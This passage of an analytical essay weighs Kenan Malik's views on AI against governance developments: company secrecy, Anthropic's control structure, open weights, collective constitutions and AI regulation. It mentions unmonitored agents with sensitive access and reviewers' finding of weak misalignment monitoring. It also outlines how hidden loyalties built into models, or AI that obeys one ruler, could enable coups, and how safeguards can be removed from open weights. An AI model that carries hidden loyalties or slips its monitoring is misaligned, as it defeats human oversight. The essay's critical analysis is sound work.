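This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias, but it is weaker evidence against Malik, who is mainly concerned with what powerful people put on the agenda. Survey respondents can rate every risk highly, but parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

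The evidence about governments is mixed. When British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, which is the kind of narrowing Malik feared. But they also gave it a team to study existing crimes such as fraud and child abuse. In the US, President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered civil rights and labour as well as dangerous future models, though O'Sullivan argues that its toughest demands were about the models. President Trump, who wanted less regulation of any kind, revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, which was a defeat for both campaigners against bias and campaigners against catastrophe.

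### What companies keep secret

AI companies have a better case for keeping some things secret than others, and their best case is for the weights of a very capable model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. Once it publishes the weights, others can retrain the model to answer those requests, and nobody can recall the copies. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, its maker would be right to withhold the weights, even if doing so were also profitable.

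Companies have a much weaker case for hiding evidence of how dangerous their models are and how well they control them. Citizens need that evidence to judge whether the rest of the secrecy is justified.

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with parts redacted. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public therefore saw more reassuring evidence than the reviewers did, which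 is close to what Malik had warned about.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would give that reason whether it feared a reckless race or wanted to protect its lead, so readers can't tell from it whether removing the evidence serves the public or the shareholders.

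Anthropic has still told outsiders more than a company interested only in shielding itself would. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several embarrassing admissions, including one case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. METR was also free to publish a disagreement that was awkward for Anthropic. It explained in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

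Anthropic now gives evaluators like METR access much like an employee's, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't send its supervisors home when it dislikes their findings. Malik would probably see a select few at Anthropic inviting another select few to check them.

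### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's flotation let the public own shares but gave them little control. Fortune described the arrangements in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have their own company, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

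Anthropic's structure addresses one weakness that Altman's return exposed at OpenAI, since investors can't simply outvote the people responsible for the mission. But it does so by concentrating power further. The founders may use that power well, and giving shareholders more votes wouldn't make Anthropic democratic, because shareholders vote in proportion to their money. Malik would object that the people AI affects have no vote in either case. They can influence the company only through governments or by refusing to buy its products.

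### How far open weights spread power

Malik hoped in 2025 that cheap and open models would help democratise AI, and to some extent they have. He complained that DeepSeek's chatbot wouldn't discuss Tiananmen Square, and within weeks the American company Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer such questions and published the result. Perplexity couldn't have done this with a closed model. But the same freedom lets people remove safeguards, and anyone who welcomes changes like Perplexity's has to address that risk too.

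Open models are also getting better and coming from more countries. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. For many users that is a good bargain, and the open weights leave them less exposed to another company's prices and rules.

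The power to build such models has spread much less. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) reports that the same few companies were at the top of the industry as two years earlier, and lists Amazon among Anthropic's backers. The largest open models need expensive hardware to run, and a company that has published one model can choose not to publish the next.

Some open models may also depend on closed ones. US security agencies have accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that one US official considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one of several factors. If the official is right, open weights weaken the leading companies' hold on customers, but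 those companies still decide what gets developed next.

### AI-enabled coups

Malik treats AI's problems as social rather than existential. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a danger that is both. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the fact that rulers depend on other people. A coup can fail when enough soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate, but sufficiently capable AI could do their work without refusing.

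Davidson and his colleagues see three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models, which armies and ministries would then use. Or a company's leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone who might resist.

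In each case powerful people exploit a tool at everyone else's expense, as Malik describes, and the result could be a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. This makes his worry about concentrated power more serious, but he can no longer contrast it with fear of catastrophe. He must also give up some of his scepticism about the technology, because the coup works only if AI becomes good enough to replace an army and a civil service.

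Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share both access to the systems and information about their capabilities among several independent parties. This sharing would address much of Malik's complaint about secrecy without anyone publishing dangerous weights. A government would probably have to require it, since a company with the best model has little reason to give up its advantage. Someone would also need to monitor the government, because a head of state might attempt a coup.

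## Whose values and whose rules

Any plan to share power over AI needs rules for the machines and for the people who own them. Malik asks who gets to write both sets of rules.

### Malik's case against alignment

People in Silicon Valley who think AGI is near hope that aligning it with human values will protect humanity. In his November 2023 column, Malik questions this hope, asking what those values are, who defines them and what happens when they clash. People disagree about values, and he thinks they disagree more now that many shared standards have broken down. Some would trade a good deal of free speech and privacy for less hatred online and others wouldn't, so a company that aligns its chatbot with human values has to take sides.

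Malik then argues that algorithmic bias, or systematic unfairness in a program's outputs, shows what is wrong with the idea of aligning AI to human values. He says programs are prone to bias "precisely because they are aligned to human values". Developers train them on data from a world full of discrimination, and the programs carry that discrimination into criminal justice, healthcare and recruitment.

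The first argument is sound, but the second uses "values" in two senses. Suppose a firm trains a recruitment program on its past hiring decisions, and its managers had tended to pass over women. Many of them may have sincerely believed in equal treatment and would be embarrassed to see the pattern. The program learns to match their conduct, not the values they would endorse.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes the preferences people reveal by their behaviour from their ideal preferences, their interests and their values. People can be mistaken about what is right, so he concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". By his account, the recruitment program failed at alignment. Malik is still right to warn against treating past behaviour as a guide to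 values, because a developer who did so would automate the discrimination.

Some bias also has nothing to do with society's values. Malik himself wrote in June 2023 that the design of facial recognition software makes it worse at identifying people of colour, which is a defect in the product. Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* sets out another explanation, from the economist Maximilian Kasy, that programs pursue the objectives their owners choose, and owners mostly choose profit. Kasy's explanation would have suited Malik's wider argument better than the one he gave, because it attributes bias to particular people with power rather than to everyone's prejudices.

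### Alignment researchers on whose values to choose

Malik writes as if the people working on alignment had overlooked the question of whose values to use, but Gabriel had made it central three years earlier. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical problem, how to make a system reliably follow any principle, and a normative one, which principles to choose. He doubts that engineers can solve the first and leave the second for later, because the way a system is built may make some values easier to instil than others. For instance, training a program to maximise a reward fits a morality of maximising happiness more easily than one of rights that nobody may override. To choose the principles, Gabriel looks for a process that people who disagree about morality could all accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory.

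Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried such a process in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by "Constitutional AI", in which the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of two draft answers is better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public wrote the list instead. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals for how a chatbot should behave, and each could add proposals after voting 30 times.

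Huang and colleagues scored each proposal by its support in two groups of participants, which software had sorted by how they voted. The score was the share of one group that agreed with the proposal multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the proposal scored 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. A proposal that the larger group strongly supported and the smaller group strongly opposed could not pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because the scoring protects the smaller group. But it protects only groups that vote differently from each other. Disabled people, for example, might be spread across both groups and outvoted in each.

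The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. This is a problem for Malik's second argument, because both models learned from the same data, drawn from the same discriminatory world, and a different set of principles still made one of them less biased.

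The experiment offers better support for Malik's argument about who decides. The researchers wrote 21 sample proposals, removed others they considered irrelevant or unclear, and set the cutoff for inclusion so that the public's list had as many ideas as Anthropic's. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The model had to resolve conflicts between principles, so Malik's question about what happens when values clash went unanswered. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk, but not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one or whom it should sell to.

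Little has come of the experiment. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) says the company added one principle from it, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposed that the public set the aims and experts work out the rules that serve them, but Anthropic still writes Claude's constitution itself. It was also unclear how much any constitution achieves. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows each principle in its constitution. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

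Lindsey's remark concerns the technical problem, which Malik passes over. Gabriel distinguishes a minimal kind of alignment, which keeps AI within some plausible set of values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from the more ambitious aim of giving it the best values for a whole society. Malik's objection is strong against the ambitious version but weaker against the minimal one, because people who disagree about free speech can agree that an agent shouldn't break into a health service's data portal, though someone still has to work out how to prevent it.

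### Regulation from below and from above

In his June 2023 column, Malik moves from the values in AI systems to the laws governing them. He contrasts regulation that lets people "collectively shape" technology with regulation "imposed from the top" to protect humans from machines.

Malik doesn't say how to tell the two apart, and an ordinary law can be both. Parliament imposes seat belt rules from above to protect people, and voters can elect a parliament that repeals them. He seems to object to rule-making that protects citizens but gives them no part in it.

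Malik's fullest statement on regulating technology companies predates ChatGPT. In *Free Speech, Big Tech and Broken Politics* (2021), written after Twitter and Facebook banned Donald Trump, he compared social media to London's privately owned squares, which look public but whose owners make the rules and needn't publish them. He thought most people want open debate, less hate speech, and limits on both corporate and state power, but that more of one often means less of another. He accepted that breaking up the big companies "may be necessary", though it might fragment public debate without reducing hatred. He wanted democratic accountability but didn't trust states to be better gatekeepers than corporations. He pointed out that Poland had moved to fine companies for deleting lawful posts in the same week that it put gay activists on trial for giving the Virgin Mary a rainbow halo.

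That column is unusually candid about drawbacks, and Malik includes himself among those who stress only the benefits of their own approach. But neither that column nor his columns on AI propose a regulator, a licence or a bill.

### The Online Safety Act

Malik's main worry about actual rules is that they can strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. In November 2023 he wrote that many attempts to regulate disinformation give technology companies even greater powers to police the public. In the same passage he cited Britain's new Online Safety Act as a law that puts protection from harm ahead of free speech and privacy.

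Two years earlier, in *Free Speech and Political Expediency*, Malik (2021) had objected that the draft threatened companies with huge fines for failing to remove lawful speech that was "harmful", even "indirectly", when nobody knew what that meant. He thought whatever is legal offline should be legal online. Parliament partly met his objection by removing the duty to tackle material that was legal but harmful to adults before it passed the bill, according to Full Fact, a fact-checking charity. The change followed public criticism, so it is a fair example of citizens shaping a rule collectively.

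His worry about company power has held up better than his prediction about lawful speech. Under the Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing in its duties. Because a platform risks a fine if it deletes too little, it has a reason to delete too much, which mostly risks annoying users. The Bennett School (2025), a policy institute at Cambridge, published an article whose author had predicted this over-policing and considered it acceptable. Someone who helped draft Ofcom's guidance on age checks wrote in The Guardian that its broad principles let companies interpret the law poorly, but that prescribing specific measures would have brought accusations of authoritarianism.

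Ministers gained power too. The encyclopedia article *Online Safety Act 2023* says the minister can direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice for reasons of public policy, national security or public safety, though Ofcom needs a court's permission to restrict access to a service. The Spectator saw the Act as designed to control the channels through which people organise dissent. The evidence for over-policing can be explained without such a design, since a cautious company facing a large fine will delete lawful posts whatever ministers intended.

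Supporters of the Act reasonably answer that platforms already policed speech before it, by rules they wrote for their own profit. *The Press and the Online Safety Act* (Petley, 2025) describes a view common among the Act's human rights critics that harmful material is an inevitable product of that business model. Repealing the Act would leave the companies with as much control over what people read and fewer duties.

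*Disinformation v Emotional Manipulation* (2026), by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, unexpectedly supports Malik on disinformation. It says the internet has undoubtedly changed the terrorist threat in Britain, but calls disinformation "a concept of limited use if any". It warns that an approach based on disinformation turns into an argument about free speech, in which the absolutists have some good points.

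### Applying Malik's standard

Malik never offers a test for good regulation, but what he praises and attacks suggests one based on who decided on the rule, who can contest it, and whose power grows as a result. This is an interpretation of his columns, and he might well have added other criteria.

Surveillance is the issue closest to Malik's own interests. *Can We Escape Surveillance Culture?* (Malik, 2019) described a man who covered his face as he passed a police facial recognition trial in east London. Officers stopped him, photographed him and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. Malik reported that the software was inaccurate and racially biased, but he gave more weight to the technology writer Jamie Bartlett's fear that it might one day work very well. He ended with a warning from the entrepreneur Maciej Ceglowski that people can no more opt out of such surveillance than they can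 escape car culture by refusing to drive. If no individual can opt out, any choice about surveillance has to be made collectively.

Malik mentioned "pushbacks" in San Francisco and Oakland. San Francisco's supervisors had just voted to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Representatives whom residents could remove made that decision in public, and it reduced the power of the police, so it passes on all three counts. The ban was harder to enforce, and the Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A similar rule would have protected Randal Reid only if the police who sought his arrest had obeyed it.

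The votes on data centres in November 2026 were more democratic still. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and that voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These are the present, social harms that Malik wants people to talk about. But a town can decide only what companies build there. A company that loses can try another town, and none of these votes settled what AI would be used for.

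The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is much harder to judge by this standard. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

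If what matters is who decided, the government has the better claim, because Americans elected it and nobody elected Anthropic, whose founders keep most of the votes even after its flotation. But if what matters is whose power grows, the concern is the state, which would gain more power over the surveillance that has worried Malik since 2018. His 2021 remark that states are no better than corporations as gatekeepers explains why he might dislike both sides, but not which should win. Congress could pass its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would give the restrictions a democratic basis instead of leaving them in a private contract.

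### When voters want protection from extreme risks

Malik's contrast assumes that fear of catastrophe comes from above. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) argued that the act would cover systems already in use. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent systems. UnHerd (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted it.

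Neither bill has become law. Malik would probably think both are based on a fantasy, and he could fairly ask what a new department would do with its powers, or why a campaign group was writing legislation. But elected politicians are publicly proposing to restrict the companies, through legislatures that can reject the idea. The bills therefore apply the democratic pressure that the Egbert manoeuvre shields a technology from. If voters came to support them, collectively shaping the technology and protecting humans from machines would be the same policy. Malik could still argue that those voters were wrong about the risk, but he couldn't consistently call their wish for protection undemocratic.

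### Burnham's compact

Even if American voters unanimously chose to pause advanced AI, companies elsewhere could carry on developing it, and people in most countries have no vote over the leading AI companies. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that a Trump administration decision to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model caused a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the US.

Malik is wary of arguments about an AI race. In 2025 he wrote that obsession with DeepSeek's Chinese origins could hide the fact that censorship and surveillance are problems with all AI. This is a good answer when the harm is local, since San Francisco didn't need China's agreement to restrain its own police, but it doesn't address dangers that cross borders, such as an AI agent that could do serious damage from anywhere.

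The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on 30 November for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, telling governments and the public about risks and incidents, letting independent experts check developers, and preventing bad actors from using AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

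Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which is close to Malik's view. But the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose people can't vote their rulers out. Malik would also want to know which humans are meant in "Humans must always retain control", since a dictator who had firm control of his country's AI would satisfy that principle.

By Malik's standard, the compact's most useful parts are disclosure and independent checks, because citizens anywhere could use the information to press their own governments. But these measures would depend on countries enforcing them, and G20 agreements usually aren't binding. A compact negotiated by heads of government would also be harder for voters to amend than a national law. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), Burnham has indicated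 that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. If he keeps to that order, Parliament will have to wait for other governments to agree, and British voters can't remove those governments.
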